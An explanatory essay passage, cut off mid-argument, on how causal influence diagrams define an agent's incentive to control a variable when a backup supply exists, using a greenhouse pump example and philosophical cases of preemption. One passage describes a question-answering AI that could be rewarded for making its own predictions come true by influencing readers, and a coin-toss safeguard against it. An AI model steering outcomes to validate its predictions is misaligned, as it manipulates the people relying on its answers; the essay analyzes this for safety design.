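# Does an agent have an incentive to control a variable when a backup would produce the same result?

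## Causal models of a decision, and four kinds of backup

In decision theory, an agent has an incentive to control a variable when influencing that variable is a means to something the agent values. People who build automated systems want to know about such incentives so that they can tell, before switching a system on, which parts of the world it is likely to interfere with. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, consider a program that recommends posts to a user and is scored by clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's opinions, but not to make those opinions more predictable in order to get clicks more easily. Posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks, so whether the program has an incentive to change opinions is a question about causes. They analyze it with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables influence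 which and marks the agent's decision and its goal.

The answer is less clear when the result has a second source. Suppose a small program, the controller, decides whether to water a greenhouse by switching on a pump that draws groundwater from a well. The greenhouse is also connected to the town mains, and mains water is just as good for the plants. The decision $D$ is 1 if the controller switches on the pump and 0 if it doesn't. $X$ is the groundwater draw (1 if water comes up, 0 if not), and $B$ is the mains water, the backup. The controller's utility $U$ is 1 if the plants get water and 0 if they stay dry, regardless of how much electricity or groundwater it uses.

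Suppose the mains would have watered the plants anyway. Whether the controller has an incentive to control the groundwater draw then depends on what we mean by an incentive and, less obviously, on what turns the mains on.

### Variables, functions and interventions

The diagrams are based on the structural causal model, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four parts, $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$. $V$ is the set of variables that the modeller wants to describe. $F$ contains a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and its own random input. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of these random inputs, which are independent of each other, and $P$ gives their probabilities. No variable may affect itself, either directly or through other variables. All the randomness in the model therefore comes from $\mathcal{E}$. Once the random inputs have their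 values, written together as $\varepsilon$, the functions determine every variable in $V$, one after another.

An intervention, $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob at high, the meat comes out well done. If an intervention then sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the knob stays at high, because changing the flame affects what it causes and not what causes it.

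For any variable $W$, the potential response $W_x$ is the value that $W$ takes after the intervention $do(X = x)$, with the same random inputs as before. So $U_0$, with the intervention on $D$, is the utility the controller would get given the same day's random inputs if something forced it not to pump.

### Adding a decision

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop. It has three kinds of node. The agent chooses the values of decision nodes and wants the values of utility nodes to be high, and the rest are ordinary variables. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility node represents direct causal influence. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent can see that variable before it chooses.

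A structural causal influence model adds functions and probabilities to the diagram for every variable except the decision. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the construction in 2002 under another name, and Everitt and colleagues gave it its current name. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces its ancestry to Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, which first combined Pearl's kind of causation with game theory. The diagrams are still in regular use. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

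The influence model has no function for $D$, so the agent must supply one. This function, called a policy $\pi$, takes what the agent observes and a random input, which allows for random choices, and returns a decision. Adding a policy turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and potential responses work as before. Each policy has an expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility, so there can be more than one optimal policy.

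The greenhouse controller observes nothing, so its policy is a single number, the probability $p$ that it pumps. Adding a soil probe with an arrow into $D$ would let the policy depend on the probe's reading. Response incentives concern whether every optimal policy would respond to that reading.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the diagram shows only which variables are inputs to which, while the model also specifies the functions and probabilities. Two greenhouses can therefore have the same diagram even if their water supplies combine in different ways.

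### A nested counterfactual by hand

We also need notation for changing a decision while letting the change affect the outcome by only one route. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. If the lecture is not online, we can consider what the test results would be if it stayed offline but attendance dropped to what it would have been with the lecture online. This counterfactual is called "nested" because it intervenes on attendance, using a value that comes from a second, imaginary intervention on the lecture.

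For the greenhouse the symbol is $U_{X_d}$: the utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the decision itself stays as it was. Everitt and colleagues define it as

$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) := U_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon).$$

To see how this works, suppose the mains is disconnected and the well is dry one day in ten. Let $W$, the random input of $X$, be 1 when the well holds water and 0 when it is dry, so that $X = D \times W$. Suppose also that the electricity for pumping costs 0.2, so that $U = X - 0.2D$. The controller pumps ($D = 1$), which is the right choice because $U$ then averages 0.7, compared with 0 if it does nothing. We now want to find $U_{X_0}$.

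On a day when the well holds water ($W = 1$), the controller pumps ($D = 1$), so $X = 1$ and $U = 0.8$. The inner step computes what $X$ would have been if the controller had not pumped, with the same well on the same day: $X_0 = 0 \times 1 = 0$. Only this value carries over from the imagined day. The next step returns to the real day, when the controller did pump, and sets $X$ to 0. With $X = 0$ and $D = 1$, $U$ is $0 - 0.2 = -0.2$, because the pump still runs and adds to the bill but the plants get no water. On a dry day, the result is also $-0.2$.

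| Quantity, when the controller pumps | Well holds water (0.9) | Well dry (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$, as things are | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| $U_{X_0}$, only the groundwater changes | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| $U_0$, the decision itself changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. In $U_0$ the controller does not pump, so there is no bill. In $U_{X_0}$ the change in the decision affects only the groundwater, so the bill remains.

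If the controller had instead left the pump off, then $X_1 = W$ and $U_{X_1} = W - 0$, which averages 0.9. This result includes the benefit of the groundwater but not the cost of the electricity to pump it, so it is better than either decision can produce. A nested counterfactual can therefore describe an outcome the agent cannot bring about. Everitt and colleagues nonetheless base their best-known concept, the instrumental control incentive, on comparing $U_{X_d}$ with $U$.

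A table of probabilities is enough for many purposes, but the model needs functions to define quantities like this one. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a sprinkler and grass. In one model, nine lawns in ten are healthy only when the sprinkler is on, and the tenth is healthy only when it is off. In a second model, one lawn in ten is always healthy, one in ten is never healthy, and the other eight are healthy only when the sprinkler is on. (Carey's printed shares for the second model are 5, 90 and 5 percent, which do not quite make the two models match; 10, 80 and 10 do.) Both models predict healthy grass nine times in ten with the sprinkler on and one time in ten with it off, so no experiment with the sprinkler can distinguish them. But they differ on the probability that a lawn that is healthy now would be healthy with the sprinkler on.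 If the sprinkler runs half the time, that probability is 90 percent in the first model and 100 percent in the second.

$U_{X_d}$ likewise takes $D$ from one world and $X$ from another. Carey reports that some statisticians object to such "cross-world" quantities because nobody can measure them without assumptions that no experiment could check. That is a fair objection to using them in practice, but it doesn't apply to the greenhouse example, which specifies the equations and so gives every counterfactual a definite value.

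### Four backups

From here on, the pump costs nothing again, the well never runs dry, and $X = D$. The cases differ in where the other water, $B$, comes from. In all of them, one supply is enough for the plants and a second adds no benefit, so utility is $U = \max(X, B)$.

Case A is the choice-triggered backup. The wire that starts the pump also holds the mains valve shut. If the controller does not choose the well, the valve opens, so $B = 1 - D$.

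Case B is the failure-triggered backup. The mains valve is not connected to the controller. It opens when a sensor in the well pipe detects no water, so $B = 1 - X$.

In case C, the backup is always on. The mains run whatever the controller does, so $B = 1$ and no arrow in the diagram points into $B$.

Case D, the twin routes, has no mains. One command opens both the well and a rain tank, and either is enough. $Y$ is the tank water, so $X = D$, $Y = D$ and $U = \max(X, Y)$.

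| Case | Second supply | Controller pumps ($D = 1$) | Controller does not pump ($D = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, choice-triggered | $B = 1 - D$ | $X = 1,\ B = 0,\ U = 1$ | $X = 0,\ B = 1,\ U = 1$ |
| B, failure-triggered | $B = 1 - X$ | $X = 1,\ B = 0,\ U = 1$ | $X = 0,\ B = 1,\ U = 1$ |
| C, always-on | $B = 1$ | $X = 1,\ B = 1,\ U = 1$ | $X = 0,\ B = 1,\ U = 1$ |
| D, twin routes | $Y = D$ | $X = 1,\ Y = 1,\ U = 1$ | $X = 0,\ Y = 0,\ U = 0$ |

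The rows for A and B are identical, so even a thousand-day log of all four variables, under any policy, would not show which greenhouse it came from. But the wiring is different, and a jammed pump would reveal it. If the controller gives the command and no water comes up, the plants in case A go dry because the command has already shut the mains valve. In case B, the sensor detects an empty pipe and the mains open.

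Everitt and colleagues make the same point with two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, though only one includes the arrow from $X$ to $U$. If $X$ does affect $U$, only the diagram with the arrow gives the right incentives. This is why they require every arrow to represent real causation. Older influence diagrams require only that whatever varies with the decision lie downstream of it, and the order of variables further along is partly a matter of convenience. That standard would allow a diagram of the greenhouse in case B with the mains valve wired to the controller.

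Philosophers who study causation have worked on similar cases for decades, though they ask about blame for past events rather than incentives. They use the word preemption for cases where a backup stands down because the main route is in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives two standard examples. In the first, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin's act stops the second whether or not the shot hits, as in case A. In the second example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. The equations for this example make Billy's hit depend on Suzy's rock failing to hit, and they set the shattering equal to the maximum of the two hits. Given that Billy throws, this is exactly case B.

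Symmetric overdetermination is the usual term for cases where both routes deliver at once and neither displaces the other. It fits case D when the controller pumps, and it also fits case C, although the mains supply in C doesn't depend on the controller, while both supplies in D depend on the same command. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) aims to define preemption and overdetermination with structural equations because the meaning of these terms is hard to pin down, and the equations are a safer guide than the terms here too.

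Case A also has an additive variant. Keep $X = D$ and $B = 1 - D$, but let utility count units of water, $U = X + B$. Pumping yields $1 + 0$ and not pumping yields $0 + 1$, so the table row and the diagram are unchanged. The sum and the maximum differ only when both supplies run, where the sum is 2 and the maximum is 1. No decision in case A produces that state, because the valve keeps exactly one supply running. An intervention can produce it by leaving the pump off, so that the mains run, and forcing groundwater into the pipe by other means. The same change would be of little use in case C, where the sum would be 2 for pumping and 1 for not pumping, so the choice would affect utility despite the backup.

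### A backup that sometimes fails

Real mains have outages, so let $R$ be a random input that equals 1 with probability $r$, the reliability of the backup, and 0 otherwise. The backup now delivers only when $R = 1$, so $B = (1 - D)R$ in case A, $B = (1 - X)R$ in case B and $B = R$ in case C.

If the controller pumps, the groundwater arrives and utility is 1 in each of these three cases. If it does not pump, everything rests on the mains, and utility is 1 with probability $r$. A controller that pumps with probability $p$ can therefore expect

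$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot r = r + p(1 - r).$$

The additive variant of case A gives the same formula. If the mains work 90 days in 100 ($r = 0.9$), the expected utility is $0.9 + 0.1p$. Always pumping is then the only optimal policy, and it yields 0.1 more utility than never pumping. At $r = 0.99$ the advantage shrinks to 0.01, but always pumping is still the only optimal policy. At $r = 1$ the term with $p$ disappears. The controller gets exactly 1 whether it always pumps, never pumps or tosses a coin every morning, so every policy is optimal in cases A, B and C.

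Case D is different, however reliable the rain tank is. Expected utility is $p$, so pumping raises it by a full point and is the only optimal policy. An unreliable rain tank, $Y = DR$, doesn't change the expected utility, because the well alone is enough whenever the controller gives the command, and neither supply opens without the command.

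## The total-effect view: no net difference, no incentive

With fully reliable mains, the controller in cases A, B and C gets a utility of exactly 1 whether it pumps or not. On the simplest view of incentives, it therefore has no incentive to control the groundwater draw. The controller can choose only $D$, not how much groundwater comes up, whether the mains run or whether the plants get water. If both values of $D$ yield the same utility, it has nothing to gain by pumping.

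This view relies on the total effect, the change in an outcome when we change the decision and let every consequence follow. For the greenhouse it is

$$TE = \mathbb{E}[U_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_0],$$

the average utility when something forces the controller to pump, minus the average when something forces it not to. $X$ does not appear in the formula. Anything the pump command does to the well, the valve or the sensor has already had its influence on $U_1$ and $U_0$.

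The total effect is also easy to measure. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes it as the quantity that a controlled experiment normally assesses. In the greenhouse, we could toss a coin every morning to decide whether the pump runs, and compare the average results of the two groups of days. We don't need to know what would have happened on the same day under the other decision, so the complaint about unmeasurable "cross-world" quantities doesn't apply.

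Decision theory gives a reason to connect this quantity with incentives. Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge each act by what would happen if it performed that act. In the early version that Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, attributes to Stalnaker and to Gibbard and Harper, the expected utility of an act $a$ is

$$\sum_{o} P(\text{if the agent did } a,\ o \text{ would result}) \times V(o),$$

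where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes and $V(o)$ is the value of each to the agent. For the greenhouse, this sum is $\mathbb{E}[U_1]$ for pumping and $\mathbb{E}[U_0]$ for not pumping, and the difference between them is the total effect. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore ranks its two options by the total effect and by nothing else. If an incentive is something that can tip a choice, a route whose contribution the backup fully replaces cannot supply one.

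### The total effect in the four cases

The total effect is the advantage of always pumping over never pumping, which is $1 - r$ in cases A, B and C and 1 in case D.

| Case | Average utility if the controller pumps | Average utility if it does not | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | $r$ | $1 - r$ |
| A, additive variant, $r = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value $1 - r$ is an average over two kinds of day. Pumping makes no difference when the mains work and a difference of a full point during an outage. The average matters to the controller because it observes nothing and has to use the same rule on both kinds of day. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, quotes Ellery Eells calling the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", because it changes with the mix of circumstances in the population. That is a reasonable complaint if we are looking for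 causal laws, but the controller has to choose a single rule for the whole mix.

### What the controller would pay to pump

Now suppose each day of pumping costs $c$, so that $U = \max(X, B) - cD$. In cases A, B and C, pumping yields $1 - c$ and not pumping yields $r$ on average. The controller pumps only if $1 - c$ is at least $r$, and it strictly prefers to pump when

$$1 - r > c.$$

The left side is the total effect on whether the plants get water. If the mains work 90 days in 100, the controller will pump at a cost of 0.05, because pumping yields 0.95 on average and not pumping yields 0.9. If the mains work 99 days in 100, it won't, because not pumping then yields 0.99. With perfect mains, it won't pump at any positive cost. In case D, the controller pumps at any cost below 1, however good the rain tank is.

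The total effect measures the size of the incentive, which is the highest price at which the well is still worth using. It does not measure how often the controller pumps, because a controller that can pump for free will do so every day for even the smallest advantage.

The size of the total effect also depends on what the controller observes. With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, a controller that observes nothing never pumps and averages 0.9. If an alarm reports outages before the controller decides, the total effect of pumping on the watering is 0 on most days and 1 during outages. The controller then pumps only during outages and averages $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$.

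Philosophers have discussed a case much like the greenhouse with perfect mains and a small cost. You want a window broken, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. You could throw your own rock, which would knock the other aside and break the window, but this would take some effort. The example comes from Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), which argues that we should evaluate actions by what would happen if we performed them. Hedden thinks this differs from causal decision theory, because throwing would cause a good result that was going to happen anyway. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory already used counterfactuals this way. Both agree that you have no reason to throw.

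Gallow explains this by distinguishing causal influence from token causation. You have causal influence if your choice affects whether the window breaks, and this determines what you control. Token causation concerns which event brought about the breakage, and it matters for blame. If you throw, you owe the owner a new window, even though you had no control over whether the old one would break. Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory*, similarly holds that such cases trouble causal decision theory only if we read an intuitive notion of causation into it. In the greenhouse with perfect mains, likewise, a controller that pumps does water the plants, but it never had any control over whether they would get water.

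### Routes that cancel

However, the total effect can be zero even when there is a lot of causation. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) retells the standard example, which Hesslow published in 1976. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a significant risk factor for thrombosis. Among fertile, sexually active women under 35 who don't smoke, the pills reduce the overall risk.

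Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that out of 1,000 women, 400 would become pregnant without the pill and none with it. Pregnancy causes 5 cases of thrombosis per 1,000 pregnancies, and the pill causes 1 case per 1,000 users. The pill then prevents 2 cases and causes 1, so there is one fewer overall. If the pill itself caused 2 cases, its total effect on thrombosis would be zero, even though it would still give two women thrombosis.

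Hitchcock compares this with Newtonian mechanics, where component forces add up to a net force. The pill has a component effect along each route and a net effect, also called the total effect. This distinction, which goes back to Hitchcock's *A Tale of Two Effects* (2001), explains why "Do birth-control pills cause thrombosis?" seems to have two correct answers.

The additive variant of case A has the same structure. Pumping adds one unit of groundwater and removes one unit of mains water, so the component effects are $+1$ and $-1$ and the net effect is 0. Weinberger notes that in a linear model like this one, we can multiply the coefficients along each route and add the results. When utility is the maximum of the two supplies, the value of one supply depends on the other, so we can't divide the total as simply.

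The controller brings up the groundwater, which contributes a full unit of water. The objection is that it seems odd to say the controller has no incentive to control the groundwater just because something else would have made up the loss.

David Lewis had the same problem defining causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he started from the idea that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. As a test for causes, this is too strict when there is a backup. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, gives the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses nerve. The trainee shoots and the victim dies, but the victim would have died anyway. (The equations are those of case A, with the trainee's bullet in place of the groundwater.) Lewis's solution in 1973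 was to look for a chain of dependence. The bullet would not have been in the air if the trainee had not fired. If the bullet had vanished in flight, the victim would have lived, because the trainee had fired and so the supervisor had not. This solution works when the backup is ruled out before the main route finishes. It fails for Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits the bottle. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis instead tested whether small changes in the cause would have changed when or how the effect happened.

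Most philosophers took such cases to refute the simple test. Northcott, in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, thinks they gave up the test too early, because people's judgments about backups are inconsistent. In one of Northcott's cases, a hotel guest, Fred, returns an unused drink coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who gets a free drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons. Samples of about 40 people rated causal claims from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average rating was 5.59 for the claim about Fred, but 2.24 for a claim about a meteorite that breaks a window just before a second one would have. The survey was about causes, so it doesn't settle what counts as an incentive, but it does show that ignoring a route with a ready replacement doesn't always contradict common sense.

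### Why choice follows the net effect

A defender of the total-effect view can accept everything Hesslow's example shows about causation. The pill does cause thrombosis by one route, and the groundwater does water the plants. But claims about incentives are claims about choice, and an agent that chooses an action gets its effects through all the routes together.

Hitchcock imagines a woman, Carla, who is likely to become pregnant and refuses the pill because it causes thrombosis. She is mistaken, because the pill would lower her overall risk. The pill does have the component effect that worries her, but she cannot take it and receive only that effect. In another of Hitchcock's examples, the effects along different routes cancel completely. Captain orders Assistant to shoot Victim, who overhears the order, ducks and survives. If Captain had wanted Victim to survive, giving the order would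 have been no more rational than keeping quiet, because the order that caused Victim to duck also created the danger.

Counting component effects as incentives would have strange results. In an example Hitchcock borrows from Eells, a power failure starts a university's backup generator, which keeps the library lights on. Someone who wants the lights on would have an incentive to cut the city's power, because that starts the generator. Even if an equal incentive not to cut the power cancels this one out, we can predict what the person will do only by adding up all the incentives, and their sum is the total effect.

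Component effects matter to people who can change the routes. As Hitchcock says, a drug company asked for a safer pill can't just reply that the present pill already reduces thrombosis overall. The company might be able to remove the harmful route and keep the contraception. Pearl makes a similar point about a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The total effect shows whether the drug is worth giving under present habits, but deciding whether to encourage aspirin requires knowing what the drug does with and without it.

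The defender can treat such cases as decisions with more options. In the additive variant, the greenhouse controller could be given a third command that runs the pump and leaves the mains open. This command would yield 2 units of water, while each of the old ones yields 1, so its total effect compared with either is 1. The controller would then have a reason to pump groundwater, because it could do so without losing the mains. Until it has such a command, the value of having both supplies gives the engineer a reason to rewire the greenhouse, but the controller cannot act on that reason.

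I think this reply succeeds as an account of what the agent has reason to choose.

 

### Which means, and what happens without the backup

The total effect is a property of the decision, so we need another rule to derive a claim about the groundwater from it. The obvious rule is that the controller has an incentive to control any variable on a route from $D$ to $U$, provided the total effect is not zero. By this rule, the controller in case D has an incentive to control both the groundwater and the tank water, although the plants would do just as well with only one of them.

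Case A is worse. With $r = 0.9$ the total effect is 0.1, and the mains also lie on a route from $D$ to $U$. Under the rule, the controller therefore has an incentive to control the mains, even though pumping affects the mains only by shutting a valve that might have watered the plants. We could restrict the rule to routes that help, but we need the component effects to know which routes those are.

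When the mains are perfect and pumping is free, every policy is optimal, so a controller with no incentive to pump may still pump every day. The total effect is zero whether the plants get groundwater or mains water, so it doesn't show which supply the controller is using.

We also can't tell from a total effect of zero what the controller would do without the backup. A second greenhouse might be like the one in case C, with the mains running all day, except that its pump empties into a ditch. In both, the total effect of pumping is exactly zero, and any charge for electricity keeps the pump off. If the town then disconnects the mains for good, the total effect on the watering rises to 1 in the first greenhouse, where the controller will pump at any cost below 1, but stays at zero in the second, where the pump stays off.

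## The nested-counterfactual view: what if only this variable had been different?

The total effect compares two whole days, one with the pump on and one with it off. We can test whether the controller depends on the groundwater in particular by keeping its command the same and changing only the groundwater. In case A, the pump command holds the mains valve shut. If the groundwater disappears, the plants go dry and the controller loses a full point of utility, however reliable the mains are. The total effect of pumping in the same greenhouse is only $1 - r$, or 0.01 if the mains work 99 days in 100.

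The instrumental control incentive comes from this kind of comparison. Its definition went through several versions, and the earlier ones help explain the current one.

### Control that the agent lacks

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, began with a different question: would the agent do better if it could also control $X$ directly? Their "intervention incentive" is present on $X$ when

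$$\max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_g] > \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U],$$

where $g$ is any new function for $X$ that uses the same inputs as the old one, and $U_g$ is utility with the new function in place. The older literature on influence diagrams calls this a positive value of control.

One of their examples is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness, using information from a step counter. The program has an intervention incentive on physical activity, because more activity would improve fitness. It also has one on the step count, because a more accurate count would allow better recommendations. It has no intervention incentive on an estimate of walking distance based on the step count, because the estimate adds no information.

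In this diagram, however, a calorie recommendation has no influence on how much anyone exercises. The paper acknowledges that if a variable doesn't depend on the decision, the agent can do nothing about it on a literal reading of the model, just as we can do nothing about the strength of gravity. The greenhouse has the same problem. In case C with $r = 0.9$ and a pumping cost of 0.2, the controller leaves the pump off and averages 0.9. If it could keep the mains running every day, it would average 1. It therefore has an intervention incentive on the mains, although no command it can give affects them.

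The definition also misses some means that the agent does use. Suppose we disconnect the mains and make pumping free, so that $U = X = D$. The controller pumps every day and gets 1, the highest possible utility. The pump command already gives it full control over the groundwater, so extra control would add nothing. The controller therefore has no intervention incentive on the groundwater, even though that is the only water the plants receive. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue more generally that if an agent already influences a variable, giving it full control can't tell us whether it wants to control that variable.

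The difference between having an incentive to control something and being able to control it matters for a safety proposal that the 2019 paper examines. A question-answering system is rewarded if its answer turns out to be correct. If it predicts a bankruptcy, investors may read the answer, lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system's reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded for accuracy. The state of the world still affects the reward on tails, so the intervention incentive remains, but an unread answer cannot influence the world. Everitt and colleagues had to check separately whether the system could exert that influence.

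### The present definition

In 2020 Carey, Langlois and colleagues made the agent's ability to change $X$ part of the definition. Their "control incentive" compares $U$ with the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, so it counts only changes to $X$ that a different decision would produce. This excludes gravity, and it includes the groundwater when there is no other water.

Everitt and colleagues kept this comparison in 2021 but renamed it the instrumental control incentive, because controlling $X$ is a tool for getting utility. They treated value of control as a separate concept under its old name. Their definition compares two averages, both for a given observation $z$ that the agent makes before it chooses. An instrumental control incentive is present on $X$ if the averages differ under every optimal policy $\pi$:

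$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid z] \neq \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{X_d} \mid z].$$

Here, $z$ is called the decision context. The greenhouse controller observes nothing, so we can ignore $z$ for now. The formula doesn't specify $d$, but $d$ has to differ from what the policy does, because otherwise $X$ would keep its value. If a policy always gives the same one of two commands, $d$ must be the other one. The word "every" matters when several policies tie, which a later section covers.

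The version in Carey's thesis replaces the single variable $X$ with a set of variables $\mathbf{W}$, which all take their values under $d$ at once, so $U_{\mathbf{W}_d}$ replaces $U_{X_d}$. The definition can then cover an agent that relies on several variables jointly, as the controller does in case D.

### Two copies of the command

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by supposing that the agent could influence $X$ independently of its decision's other effects. They describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

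In case A, we can picture two switches in place of the single pump command, one for the groundwater and one for the mains valve. Both start at "pump". If we flip only the groundwater switch, no groundwater comes up and the mains valve stays shut, so utility falls from 1 to 0. A real controller has only one switch, so the total-effect view leads to a different answer.

In Pearl's (2001) terminology, the incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect of $D$ on $U$ through $X$. We can isolate a direct effect by holding the variables in between fixed. We can't isolate an indirect effect this way, because a direct arrow from the decision to utility, such as the one that carries the electricity bill, has no variable on it to hold fixed. Pearl defined both kinds of effect by letting the variable in between take whatever value it would have had under the other decision, which can vary from day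 to day, instead of holding it fixed. His definitions also work when the effects of different causes don't simply add up.

The earlier greenhouse with no mains, a well that is dry one day in ten and a bill of 0.2 shows how this relates to the total effect. Pumping raised average utility from 0 to 0.7. Removing only the groundwater lowered it from 0.7 to −0.2, so the groundwater was worth 0.9. The bill accounts for the remaining −0.2:

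$$0.7 = 0.9 - 0.2.$$

For case A with free pumping, the corresponding sum is

$$1 - r = 1 + (-r).$$

The groundwater is worth 1, and shutting the mains valve carries a penalty of $r$. The total-effect view uses the sum, while the nested-counterfactual view uses only the value of the groundwater.

This way of dividing the total depends on where we start. If we start with the controller not pumping, the mains are available, and adding groundwater raises average utility only from $r$ to 1, so the groundwater is worth $1 - r$. Shutting the valve once the groundwater is there does not lower average utility. The definition starts from what the agent does under an optimal policy, so the value it gives to the groundwater depends on the policy as well as the greenhouse.

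### The value of the groundwater in each case

Suppose pumping is free and the controller always pumps, which is the only optimal policy in cases A, B and C when $r$ is below 1. Before any change, utility is 1 in every case. We now set the groundwater to the value it would have had without the pump command, $X_0 = 0$.

In case A, the backup depends on the command through $B = (1 - D)R$. The command is still "pump", so $B$ stays at 0 and $U = \max(0, 0) = 0$. The loss is 1 for every value of $r$.

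In case B, the backup depends on the groundwater, so $B = (1 - X)R$. The sensor detects the empty pipe and opens the valve, so $B = R$. Utility averages $r$, and the loss is $1 - r$.

In case C, the mains were running anyway. $B = R$ before and after the change, so the loss is again $1 - r$.

In case D, removing the groundwater leaves the tank water, because $Y = D = 1$. Utility stays at 1 and the loss is zero. The same is true if we remove only the tank water. If we remove both, utility falls to 0.

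| Case | What changes | Utility after the change | Loss | Total effect of pumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $X$ | 0 | 1 | $1 - r$ |
| B | $X$ | $r$ | $1 - r$ | $1 - r$ |
| C | $X$ | $r$ | $1 - r$ | $1 - r$ |
| D | $X$ alone or $Y$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | $X$ and $Y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With mains that work 99 days in 100, the groundwater is worth 1 in case A and 0.01 in case B. An engineer could tell the two greenhouses apart by jamming the pump while the controller is still commanding it, which measures the nested counterfactual directly. Without the command there would never be any groundwater, so $X_0$ is 0 every day and $U_{X_0}$ is utility with $X$ forced to 0. The objection that "cross-world" quantities can't be measured does not apply here, but it would if $X_d$ varied in ways that nobody could observe.

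As $r$ approaches 1, the loss disappears in cases B and C, so in those cases the nested-counterfactual view doesn't support the idea that a route can matter even when it has a perfect backup. In case A, the view differs from the total-effect view because the backup depends on the controller's command, which stays the same when we change only the groundwater.

The nested counterfactual also solves a problem with case A, where the rule based on the total effect and the routes implied that the controller had an incentive to control the mains. Under the present definition it has no such incentive, and shutting the valve is a side effect. If the mains had run as they would have without the pump command, the plants would still have had groundwater and utility would still have been 1.

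Carey has a separate concept for this, the impact incentive. Roughly, it is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than some threshold away from where a chosen baseline policy would have left it. If the baseline is never pumping, there is an impact incentive on the mains in case A, because the optimal policy shuts them off. A designer who wants the mains left alone would need to know this, even though the controller gains nothing by shutting them off.

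### Variables taken together

For case D, a list of single variables would be misleading. Neither the well nor the tank has an instrumental control incentive on its own, but the plants depend entirely on the pair. Someone who checked the variables one at a time would conclude that the controller needs neither. If the tank fails on some days, so that $Y = DR$, the expected loss from removing the groundwater is $1 - r$. With $r = 0.9$, the groundwater is worth 0.1, the tank water is still worth nothing and the pair is worth 1, so we can't add up the values of single variables to get the value of the pair.

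The additive variant of case A gives the opposite result. Here $X = D$, $B = 1 - D$ and $U = X + B$, with perfectly reliable mains. Utility is 1 whatever the controller does.

| What takes its value under the other command | Utility if the controller is pumping | Utility if it is not pumping |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ alone | 0 | 2 |
| $B$ alone | 2 | 0 |
| $X$ and $B$ together | 1 | 1 |
| $U$ itself | 1 | 1 |

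Changing only the groundwater or only the mains makes a difference of 1 under either command, but changing both makes no difference. The controller has an instrumental control incentive on each supply, but not on the pair or on its own utility.

An agent can have an incentive to control the means but not the end, which sounds odd but follows from applying the nested counterfactual to $U$ itself. $U_{U_d}$ is just $U_d$, the utility that the other decision would have produced, so the comparison gives the total effect, which is zero in this greenhouse. The same happens for any set of variables that every route from $D$ to $U$ passes through, such as the pair $\{X, B\}$, so the version for sets includes the total-effect view as a special case. Whether the controller has an incentive therefore depends on which other variables we let change along with the groundwater.

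### A means that the agent doesn't use

An instrumental control incentive can be present even if the agent never uses the variable. In case C, let $r = 0.9$ and let pumping cost $c = 0.2$, so that $U = \max(X, B) - cD$. As before, the only optimal policy is to leave the pump off, which averages 0.9. We now give the groundwater the value it would have had with the pump on, $X_1 = 1$, while the command stays at "off". The plants get water every day and there is no bill, so utility averages 1. The difference is 0.1:

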